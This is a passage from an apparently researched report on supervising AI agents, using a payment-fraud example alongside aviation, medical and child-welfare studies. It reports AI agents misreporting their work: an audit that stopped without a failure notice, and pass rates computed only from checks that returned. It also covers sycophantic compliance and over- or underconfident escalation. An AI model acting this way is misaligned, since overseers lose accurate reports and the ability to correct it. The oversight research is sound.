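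A worker could screen out a "mandatory" case only if a supervisor agreed. The published rates cover only final decisions, so they can't show how often supervisors refused or whether they opened the records themselves.

The study was also retrospective, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't remove the records or the approval rule to see which made the difference. "Wrongly flagged" means that the recalculated score was lower, and a child with a lower score could still have been in danger. Some inputs had changed for legitimate reasons, such as a different adult becoming the suspected perpetrator after the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have affected scores less than the false zeros did. The text doesn't give the number of wrongly flagged cases, so it is hard to judge how much of the nine-point difference could be chance. Workers still screened in more than half of those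 cases.

Investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgment. Among the screened-in cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that investigators never see the score, so they were not simply agreeing with it. The call workers did not find out what happened to the families, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

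#### What happened to the tool

The county has revised the tool several times. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Methodology V2* (2019), the first version ran until November 2018, and the second introduced new predictors, a new modelling method and new policies for using the tool. A third version was in use by July 2019. The county's undated page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and as a support for professional judgment.

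Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a later display that gives workers less detail in the riskiest cases. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the worker sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score. A supervisor must still explicitly approve screening the case out. A supervisor who has only the notice can't tell whether the score was just above 17 or the highest possible, so the records matter even more.

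They estimate that the tool reduced the gap between screen-in rates for Black and White children by about 3 percentage points, from about 11, mainly through high-risk cases. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, so an independent replication would be welcome. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites earlier research that found the tool's predictions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Both findings could be true, because workers using the tool may do better than either workers or the tool alone. The paper also cites a study in which call screeners had been told very little about how the tool worked, so they had to guess when to distrust it.

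### What a good handover contains

Allegheny's call workers had the case in front of them from the start, but a supervisor who receives a single disputed payment has to catch up first. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who had only been monitoring a system needed time to work out its current state before they could intervene. A supervisor needs to understand that state, what the system is likely to do next and the limits of its competence. The person handing over the case can save the supervisor much of this work by telling them six things.

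| Item | The £18,400 payment | What may happen if the supervisor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay the packaging supplier £18,400, to an account it has never used before | He approves the invoice without realising that the account is new |
| Steps already taken | The agent has approved the invoice and queued the payment, but has not instructed the bank | He tries to cancel money that has gone, or pays a second time |
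| Evidence | The supplier's email is attached, and the clerk rang the number in last year's contract | He can't tell a real confirmation from a call to the fraudster |
| What is uncertain | The person who answered couldn't name the last order, and nobody has checked who owns the account | He assumes that someone has checked everything |
| Time left | The queue goes out at 18:00 and it is now 16:40 | He leaves it until the morning |
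| Default outcome | If nobody answers, the agent pays | He thinks that it is safe to wait |

The supervisor needs the last two items together, because 80 minutes is a deadline only if the agent pays when nobody answers.

The evidence should also be kept separate from any inferences drawn from it. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military system that maintains a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. The relieving officer receives the system's observations and inferences mixed together, so they can't judge how reliable the picture is. In the finance office, "the account belongs to the supplier" might be something the bank confirmed, or something the agent concluded because the letterhead looked right.

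A supervisor can't tell from an agent's action alone why the agent took it. In one scenario, a system changes its priorities, and the commander can't tell whether it has new intelligence or has misunderstood what he wants. He needs to see the information behind the change before deciding whether to override it.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues tested a structured handover called I-PASS at nine hospitals where junior doctors cared for children. The doctor going off shift covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the tasks still to do, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor coming on then repeats the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took no longer than before.

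The hospitals had no control group and introduced training and a publicity campaign along with the checklist, so the format may explain only part of the improvement. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (Parent et al., 2018), a randomised trial in eight intensive care units, found that clinicians felt better prepared, but did not find that patients spent less time in intensive care or on a ventilator.

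Firms could easily adopt the repetition at the end of I-PASS. If the supervisor says "so I'm releasing this to the account they've always used", the clerk can correct him before he releases it.

### Remote intensive care

Doctors who supervise intensive care from a distance are in much the same position as the finance supervisor, though they have better equipment. They see vital signs, test results and video from many beds at once, but they aren't in the room with the patient or the family. Hospitals have also differed in how much they let these doctors do.

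Thomas and colleagues studied six intensive care units in *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality, Complications, and Length of Stay* (2009). Local doctors gave the remote monitoring team full authority over treatment for 655 of 2,108 patients (31%) and let it intervene for the rest only in a life-threatening emergency. The hospital death rate fell from 12.0% before the programme to 9.9% during it, but the fall was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients. The sickest patients did seem to benefit.

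*Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients* (Lilly and colleagues, 2011) reports a clearer improvement at an academic medical centre. The remote team reviewed care plans for patients admitted at night and stepped in when bedside staff were slow to respond to an unstable patient. Mortality fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, and by considerably more after adjustment. But the centre reorganised much of its intensive care at the same time, so the power to step in may have contributed only a little.

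Randomised evidence is less encouraging. In *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (2024), Pereira and colleagues randomly assigned 30 Brazilian intensive care units to receive daily video rounds led by a remote specialist or to continue as usual. They report no significant difference in length of stay or deaths.

None of these studies randomly varied how much authority the remote doctors had, so they can't establish how much a distant supervisor should have. The arrangement Thomas and colleagues describe is still a useful model for a firm, because the person who knew the patient decided in advance when an outsider could act alone. Similarly, a clerk could mark a few suppliers whose payments the supervisor should not stop without calling her first, unless he suspects fraud.

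### When the agent writes the summary

A handover can contain all six items and still mislead if the agent wrote them all. An agent that has misread an account number will probably repeat the error in its summary. Allegheny's workers could check a wrong score against the records, but a supervisor who has only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

Ferris and Bonilla found several reassuring but incomplete reports on the AI-built healthcare platform. One audit stopped running without producing a failure notice. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 80 return a result and 78 of those pass, such a report gives a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 checks are known to have passed. A supervisor can't work this out unless the report also includes the number of checks that should have run.

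The agents that reviewed the platform's code could not see the conversation in which the first agent wrote it, so they could not simply adopt that agent's explanation. But all of them were Anthropic's Claude models, so they may have missed the same problems. For difficult decisions, the platform's operator gave the same brief to models from several companies, which answered without seeing each other's replies. This guards against a weakness peculiar to one model, but if the brief leaves out the changed bank account, none of the answers will reflect it.

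She also deliberately recreated a failure to confirm that the relevant check caught it. A finance supervisor could do the same by planting a fake invoice with altered bank details to see whether the agent's summary mentions the change. Evidence from one platform can't establish how common such faults are, but this test takes very little effort.

Asking the agent for a longer summary may not help. Allegheny's tool displayed a score without the data behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether showing more detail would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros in the data, or they might have trusted the neat display and stopped opening the original records.

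The supervisor needs some evidence that did not pass through the agent. For routine payments, checking a sample each week may be enough. For a payment of £18,400 to a new account, he should open the supplier's email himself, check the bank's record of who owns the account, and ask the clerk which number she rang.

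## How does rank keep people from speaking up or stepping in?

The clerk might not tell the supervisor which number she rang unless he asks. If he has already said he wants the £18,400 paid, mentioning that the phone call sounded odd means telling her boss that he may be wrong. She might put it so gently that he doesn't notice, or assume he has already thought of it and say nothing.

Tomašev and colleagues trace the term "authority gradient" to a 1992 study of naval aviators by Alkov, Borowsky and colleagues. That study, *Trans-Cockpit Authority Gradient in Navy/Marine Aircraft Mishaps*, credits the idea to Elwyn Edwards, who thought the gradient between two pilots could be too steep, as when a domineering senior flies with an unassertive copilot, or too flat, as when both have the same rank and qualifications.

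A steep authority gradient causes errors in two ways. Juniors soften their warnings or keep them to themselves, and seniors overestimate what juniors know, so they leave too much out of their instructions. A supervisor who tells a new clerk to "do the usual checks" may mean calling the number in last year's contract, while the clerk calls the number on the invoice.

Alkov and colleagues looked for an effect of rank differences on US Navy and Marine Corps accidents. Between 1980 and 1990, helicopter crews of equal rank had 2.81 serious accidents involving crew error per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.40 for crews one rank apart and 3.45 for crews two or more ranks apart. These differences are small and not statistically significant, and the researchers had to estimate how many hours each pairing of ranks had flown. The differences in two-seat jets weren't significant either. Crews whose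 pilot far outranked the other officer had the lowest rate there, 0.50, perhaps because senior pilots fly better and only one person in those jets has the controls.

In a survey of 249 British airline pilots, 40% of the copilots admitted that they had several times failed to tell the captain about their doubts over a flight's safety. Some wanted to avoid conflict, and others deferred to the captain's authority.

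### United Airlines 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump. The cockpit lights didn't confirm that all the wheels had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed six nautical miles short of the airport. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

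The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the cockpit conversation in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The fuel gauges worked, and the crew talked about fuel repeatedly. At about 17:49 they agreed that 5,000 pounds remained. The captain then asked the flight engineer to calculate the landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air and 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel at the end. The engineer answered that this was not enough, and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". He did the calculation with 3,000 pounds anyway.

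The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute. Nobody worked out aloud that fifteen minutes would use 3,300 pounds and leave 1,700, roughly half of what the captain was counting on.

A little later the first officer asked how much fuel they had, and the engineer said about 1,000 pounds in each of the four tanks. The captain sent the engineer to check on the cabin preparations. The engineer returned and told him they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". Three thousand pounds would last less than 14 minutes. The aircraft was five nautical miles from the airport and flying away from it. The captain said "Okay" and began to discuss what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing. He asked for clearance to approach only after an engine had failed, by which time they were 19 nautical miles away.

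The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, who was preoccupied with the landing gear and failed to respond to the fuel state or to his crew's remarks about it. It also criticised the first officer and the engineer. The first officer had made "several subtle comments" about fuel but didn't say directly that they should land until after the first engine had stopped. The engineer reported the remaining fuel in pounds but didn't convert it into minutes or say that they needed to hurry.

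The NTSB concluded that the two men in this accident had failed either to grasp how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across. It added that a captain's stature "may exert subtle pressure" on a crew, but that is a general observation and doesn't establish what these two men felt. The findings therefore don't prove that rank silenced them, though people often cite the accident as proof that rank silences juniors. Everyone had been focused on the landing gear, and apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel.

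The captain also didn't tell the senior flight attendant how much time she had to prepare the cabin, although United's emergency procedure required him to. He assumed that ten or fifteen minutes would be reasonable, so he neither set a limit nor asked how long she would need, which left her with no reason to rush.

United's operations manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. The NTSB also pointed out that a captain may conclude he is right when the first officer does nothing. A finance supervisor can make the same mistake by counting the clerk's silence as a second check on the payment.

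### Six ways to give one warning

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, described eight incidents to 157 male pilots at three US airlines and asked them to write down exactly what they would say to correct a colleague's error. In one incident, the other pilot was flying towards a thunderstorm. They sorted the pilots' requests into six types, ranging from a command to a hint. The clerk could use any of these types to warn the supervisor that the agent is about to pay an unverified account.

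| Type | What the clerk says | What the supervisor still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Stop the packaging payment." | Why |
| Crew obligation | "We need to hold the packaging payment." | Why |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's hold the packaging payment." | Why, and how strongly she feels about it |
| Query | "How long would you like to hold the packaging payment?" | Whether it needs holding at all |
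| Preference | "I think it would be wise to hold the packaging payment." | Whether this is advice or an objection |
| Hint | "That new account looks odd." | What she wants him to do |

A busy supervisor can agree with the hint and send the payment anyway.

Captains mostly wrote commands, and first officers mostly wrote hints. Both became more direct when the incident was more dangerous. The captains' share of commands rose from 47% to 63%, and the first officers' share of crew obligation statements rose from 4% to 16%, but hints remained the first officers' most common choice. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* also reports that when pilots proposed to do something themselves, captains announced the action 91% of the time, whereas first officers asked for permission 57% of the time. Another 376 pilots, from three European countries, showed a similar but smaller gap between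 the ranks. In a small sample of American women, rank again affected the type of request, but gender didn't.

When Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to rate the six types, both ranks preferred crew obligation statements to commands, even in dangerous situations. The pilots also rated a remark higher when it came with a reason, and thought it just as direct. So the clerk would probably do better to say, "We need to hold this payment, because the man who answered couldn't name the last order," than to issue a command.

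Captains also rated hints from first officers as more effective than commands from them, which seems at odds with what happened at Portland. But the study defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew, and the captains were reading the remarks on paper. A captain may still miss a hint in flight when he is worrying about his landing gear.

### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

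Medicine has many similar cases. *Axing the totem pole*, from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes a student who told two surgeons she thought they were operating on the wrong side. They ignored her and removed the patient's healthy kidney, and he died a month later. She had spoken up, so training her to be more assertive might have made little difference.

In other cases nobody speaks. In *Speaking up*, Srivastava (2013) recounts how two physicians realised after a patient's death that both had doubted the patient was fit for surgery and neither had said so. When two people keep their doubts to themselves, each can easily mistake the other's silence for agreement.

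In a simulation reported in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor told anaesthesia trainees to transfuse blood into a patient who, for religious reasons, had refused transfusions under any circumstances. Most of the trainees obeyed, and most didn't question the order even when the researchers had set up the team without a hierarchy.

The trainees who do object don't all do it the same way. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight obstetrics residents went through a simulated birth in which their supervisor made a dangerous mistake. Some residents merely reported the clinical information, much as the flight engineer had reported pounds of fuel, while others deliberately arranged the facts to sway the supervisor.

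It is hard to know how well these findings carry over to real emergencies. Participants may obey more readily because they know that no patient can die, but they may also find it easier to object to an actor. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing physicians came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, and the facilitators wondered whether this made them easier for students to challenge.

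Fear of the boss is probably only part of the reason juniors stay silent. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) showed inexperienced pilots identical descriptions of two crew members, and the pilots still expected the captain to be more skilled. Milanovich and colleagues attribute this to status generalisation, the habit of treating a person's status as a sign of ability. A junior who thinks this way may drop a concern without considering whether to raise it, because she assumes the senior person must have a good reason.

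### Gradients around an agent

The clerk's relationship with her supervisor is much like a first officer's with a captain. The supervisor writes her appraisal and may well know more about fraud than she does.

The agent has no rank over the clerk and can't give her a bad appraisal, but she may still believe that it is more competent than she is. If the word "captain" is enough to make people expect skill, a dashboard that shows 99% accuracy may well be too, though Milanovich and colleagues studied pilots, not software. Contradicting the agent can also mean contradicting the manager who bought it. Assertiveness training won't help a clerk who thinks the agent's judgment is better than hers. Learning what information the agent can't get, such as how the supplier sounded on the phone, would help her more.

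The third gradient runs from the agent to the people who instruct it. If the supervisor types "pay the packaging invoice to the new account", the agent might comply even if it has evidence that the account is suspicious. Tomašev and colleagues suggest two causes, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) and a bias towards following instructions. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that for current AI systems this zone includes nearly every order that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction.

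Such compliance becomes more dangerous when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the supervisor mistakenly tells one agent to clear all overdue invoices by tonight. It passes the job to a second agent, which tells a third to make the transfers. None of these instructions is forbidden, so all three agents comply. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have some "cognitive friction", so that they challenge an instruction that is permitted but ambiguous in context, or ask a human about it.

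They argue for this from research on sycophantic language models and do not measure how often working agents give way. In one well-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and an agent that handles payments under strict instructions might behave quite differently.

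A firm could test whether its agent defers to rank by giving it twenty instructions that conflict with the purchase order, half apparently from a clerk and half from the finance director, and counting how often it objects to each sender. The test should also include some correct instructions, since an agent that queries everything would soon exhaust the people who answer its queries.

Supervisors can also assume that an agent has more information than it does, just as the captain did with the flight attendant. "Pay them as usual" is clear to a clerk who knows that a supplier's account is in dispute, but the agent may have only a record of how it paid last month.

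### Remedies and their tests

After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the aviation regulator to have airlines train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness. Flying's *A Watershed Event* describes the crash as pivotal for crew resource management, which trains whole crews in communication and decision-making.

The evidence for this training is weaker than its reputation suggests. Alkov and colleagues say the Navy's version reduced coordination problems, but the study they cite is about changes in flight instructors' attitudes. Attitudes can be a poor guide to what people say under pressure. Pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's research rated team-minded phrasing highly, but when the researchers asked other pilots what they would say, they mostly gave commands and hints.

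The NTSB made a similar request after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain on his decision to continue an approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this time it asked for role-playing or simulator exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns and captains learn to support them. The NTSB evidently didn't think the existing courses were enough, though one crash can't show that thirty years of training had failed.

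Specific practice in challenging a superior seems to work better than general encouragement. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that anaesthesia residents who had learned ways of challenging a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than residents who had received only general teamwork training. This doesn't establish that such training reduces harm to patients, but it suggests that a firm should have its clerks rehearse objecting to an actual payment.

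#### Say it twice, then act

Under the two-challenge rule, a person who raises a concern and gets no adequate answer raises it again, then acts if that also fails. In military aviation, acting can mean taking over the other pilot's duties, while in a hospital it more often means calling someone more senior. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, says the rule came from aviation and that anaesthesia courses now teach it heavily. *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up* cites evidence that the rule gives anaesthesia trainees a useful framework for assertiveness, though this doesn't show that it prevents harm.

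The rule's main attraction is that a junior doesn't have to decide, during a crisis, how long to stay polite. On United 173, the engineer's "not enough" and "that's it" might have counted as first and second challenges, but it isn't clear that he meant them as challenges or that the captain heard them that way. The rule therefore works best with agreed wording. The clerk could say, "I'm challenging this payment, because nobody has confirmed who owns the account." If she has to say it again, the payment stays on hold and goes to another manager.

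#### No penalty for stopping

A finance office might want to give its operators the protection from reprisal that offshore workers have when they stop a job. In the earlier example of 1,000 payment batches, the operator working alone made 49.5 wrong stops and six correct ones, but still saved the company $110,100.

Her own incentives could easily be the reverse. If her manager thanks her for each correct stop and reproaches her for each wrong one, she is better off letting everything through unless the thanks matter about eight times as much to her as the reproach. If he counts only her wrong stops, he will rate her as his worst clerk even though she is his most useful.

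Protecting her from penalties isn't enough, though. If she stopped all 1,000 batches, the unnecessary stops would cost $198,000, nearly as much as having no oversight. The supervisor therefore needs to review her stops and explain which ones were unnecessary, without punishing her for them.

### Strict permission to act, free permission to object

Tomašev and colleagues want steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, while aviation has spent decades trying to make captains easier to challenge. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because "gradient" can refer to who may make binding decisions for the organisation or to who may contradict whom. A firm can restrict who makes payments and still leave everyone free to object if it lets anyone stop a payment but only the supervisor release it. Airlines aim for something similar. In the Flight Safety Foundation's account of cockpit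 hierarchy, one interviewee says the captain is ultimately responsible and legally accountable, but consults the first officer and cabin crew when time permits, since the cabin crew may know more about a sick passenger.

People don't keep the two gradients separate. The clerk knows that the only man who can release the payment also decides whether she is promoted. United's crew had a captain in command and had been told to speak up, and Sydor's trainees mostly stayed quiet even in a team without a formal hierarchy. Telling people they may object is easy but probably doesn't achieve much by itself.

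An objection is more useful if it takes effect automatically. When the clerk objects, the software could hold the payment until the supervisor has spoken to her, so she doesn't have to persuade him first. The supervisor can help by asking for her opinion before he gives his own. If they still disagree about a large payment to a new account, another manager should decide, because otherwise the supervisor is ruling on a complaint about himself.

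Pausing a disputed action is the wrong response when delay is the danger. The captain of United 173 delayed landing until the plane ran out of fuel, and an objection that only paused the landing would have added to the danger. The crew needed a rule that they would begin the approach if a fuel warning went unanswered. A finance office has a few similar cases, such as a tax payment due at midnight, and should decide in advance who makes the payment if the clerk and the supervisor still disagree an hour before the deadline.

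## When should a case be escalated, and what happens while it waits?

At 16:40, an invoice agent is about to pay a packaging supplier £18,400. The account is new, so the firm's rules require someone else to decide. What happens next depends on who receives the case, how long they have to answer, and what the software does if they don't.

### One escalation, step by step

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines an Escalate operation that takes three inputs: the agent's current state σ, the context κ that explains the case, and the authority α that has to answer. The authority can be a person, an agent with more authority or another workflow. The software registers the case with the authority, sends a notification and suspends the agent until an answer arrives.

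The suspension has to begin before the agent instructs the bank. If the whole agent stops, as in the definition, payments to every other supplier are delayed along with the packaging company's. The firm would do better to hold only that payment and let the agent make the others.

An escalated case should go to someone who can supply the information or permission the agent lacks. The clerk can settle a doubt about a phone call, but only the supervisor can see that three other suppliers have moved to the same bank. Sending every case to the most senior person is simple, but it often bypasses the person who knows the answer.

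The context κ should contain the six items of a good handover, including the time left. But Escalate, unlike Pause, has no time limit of its own, so an agent that escalates to a supervisor on holiday could wait until the supervisor returns. The architecture's Defer operation waits for a condition, such as a security check, and reconsiders the case if a deadline passes first.

α answers with one of six operations: pause, escalate again, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll back to an earlier state. Plain approval isn't on the list, although in the paper's own example a human accepts or rejects a plan. The other answers are worth having. The supervisor could correct the account number, for instance, or take away the agent's permission to use changed accounts while it finishes the day's work.

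The agent then resumes from σ, its state at 16:40. While the agent waited, the clerk may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have withdrawn it. The architecture also limits how long each delegation of authority lasts, so the agent's permission to pay may have expired. The software should therefore repeat its checks before the payment goes out, even if the supervisor approved it a minute ago.

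### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | The software escalates a payment if | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size and reversibility | It is above £10,000, or the bank can't recall it | A fraudster who sends several invoices for £9,900 |
| Uncertainty | The agent is less than 95% sure that the invoice is genuine | Mistakes about which the agent is confident |
| Novelty | The firm has never paid this account | Inflated invoices from a supplier of ten years |
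| Breach of scope | The payment needs a permission the agent lacks | Bad payments within its permissions |
| Disagreement | The clerk rejects the agent's match | Cases in which both make the same mistake |
| Request from the person affected | The supplier says the account isn't theirs | Suppliers who don't know about the payment |

Ordinary code can check the amount, the account's history and the agent's permissions. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building legal and company rules into agent software, recommends such checks over asking a second language model whether an action looks all right, which would be slow and as unpredictable as the agent itself. The uncertainty trigger is weaker in this respect because it relies on the agent's own estimate of how uncertain it is.

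A limit on single payments is easy to get around. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's actions can together do serious damage even if each one matters little. The firm should probably also limit how much a supplier can receive in a week.

Baum and colleagues use the running example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would have little reason to use the agent, and if she only reviewed the overall pattern now and then, she would miss much of what she cares about. They propose that she set the conditions for escalation in advance and revise them after inspecting what the agent did. Their argument is philosophical, and she would still have the difficulty of imagining the dangerous messages before any have arrived.

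Some actions don't need to be escalated, but the operator should still know about them. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a middle tier in which medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge. That would suit a payment the bank can still recall, if somebody reads the notice in time.

Disagreement and requests from suppliers are probably the most informative triggers, because they come from people who may know something the agent doesn't. If the packaging supplier calls to say it never changed its bank details, the payment should stop at once. But the person who answers the phone has to be able to find and hold the payment.

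### Weighing the harm against the wait

The basic rule is to escalate when the harm a review can be expected to avoid exceeds the cost of the review and the delay. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_ℓ the cost of asking a person. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should escalate when

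p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w.

Suppose asking a supervisor costs the firm £20 in time and delay. If a wrong payment loses the full £18,400, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.9% sure the payment is correct. For a £90 invoice, it needs to be only 78% sure.

The formula assumes that the person who answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a supervisor who is right with probability q. When the agent has no work left to do on the case, its threshold is q minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If the supervisor is right 97% of the time, the threshold for the £18,400 payment falls to 96.9%, and an agent that is 98% sure should pay without asking. This slightly underestimates supervisors, who can often combine the agent's evidence with their own.

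The £20 isn't constant either. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits the cost of escalating into the labour for each review and a congestion cost that depends on the number of cases in the queue. On a busy afternoon, one more question to the supervisor delays the others. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, calculates the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, which leaves out this delay.

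#### When the agent misjudges its own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An overconfident agent acts too often, and an underconfident one asks too often. When the threshold is 99.9%, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by one percentage point will send the £18,400 even when the true chance of a mistake is 1.1%, accepting an expected loss of about £204 to save £20.

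Their experiment suggests that real biases are much larger. Eight language models made predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. In most trials the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, which let them estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated thresholds exceeded 100%. Neither size nor design predicted how cautious a model was.

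When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, they could infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against an actual 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some comments, so a firm that checked only the average would have missed these errors.

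Instructions and training can fix some of this. After the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Another model, trained to write out the calculation, chose correctly almost 100% of the time. But when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, its share of correct choices fell to about 84% because it used a made-up figure instead.

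The models are older and the tasks were single yes-or-no predictions, so current agents on longer jobs may do better or worse. A firm can rely less on its agent's unaided judgment by recording how often the agent is wrong about each kind of invoice and giving it those figures. For large payments to new accounts, a fixed rule is safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

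Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures real use, mainly of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but the increase was less steep.

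Many of these stops had little to do with danger. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in about 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to seek approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

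Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

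That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have got round to changing the setting, and experienced people may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The shift also suits programming better than it would suit accounts. A programmer who notices a mistake can usually run a test and restore the old code, whereas the clerk may notice the wrong account number only after the money has gone.

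The company also examined individual actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but the share would be much higher for an agent that only sends payments.

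Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study counts stops but doesn't measure whether they prevented harm.

### A model of when to ask and when to look

An agent's question achieves nothing unless someone is prepared to look into it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the agent's choice to ask together with the human's choice to oversee. At each step, the agent proposes an action and either goes ahead ("plays") or asks. At the same time, the human chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

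Overman and Bayati prove that, under two assumptions, an agent that gains by playing instead of asking at some step can't make the human worse off by doing so. The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever either party changes strategy, that party's payoff changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity called the potential. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the agent gains by playing, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's payoff is the potential plus a part that depends only on the agent's strategy, and the second assumption ensures that this part doesn't fall.

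Both assumptions could easily fail in a finance office. If a vendor trains the agent to maximise the number of invoices it pays, the agent may gain from a payment that hurts the firm. A consultant who charges for each review would benefit from being asked more often.

The simplest way to satisfy the assumptions is to give both parties the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. In one simulation, an agent crossed a grid containing lava, with a penalty of 50 for entering it and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, doing both was worthwhile whenever the risk of lava exceeded 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%. This is the same escalation rule, with a penalty included for using the reviewer's attention. After training, the agent stopped entering the lava, and the two parties intervened at about 28% of steps, down from around half.

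A more realistic test used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer looked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. But the overseer was a second language model, and the researchers built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe step. A tired human supervisor with a backlog would probably not match those figures.

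Overman and Bayati also deliberately left the supervisor's right to stop the agent out of their model, to study what would make an agent defer when nobody can force it to. In their game, a clerk who saw the agent paying an obviously fraudulent invoice couldn't intervene if the agent hadn't asked. A firm can use the model to think about escalation, but should keep a stop button that works without the agent's cooperation.

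#### When the agent knows more than the supervisor

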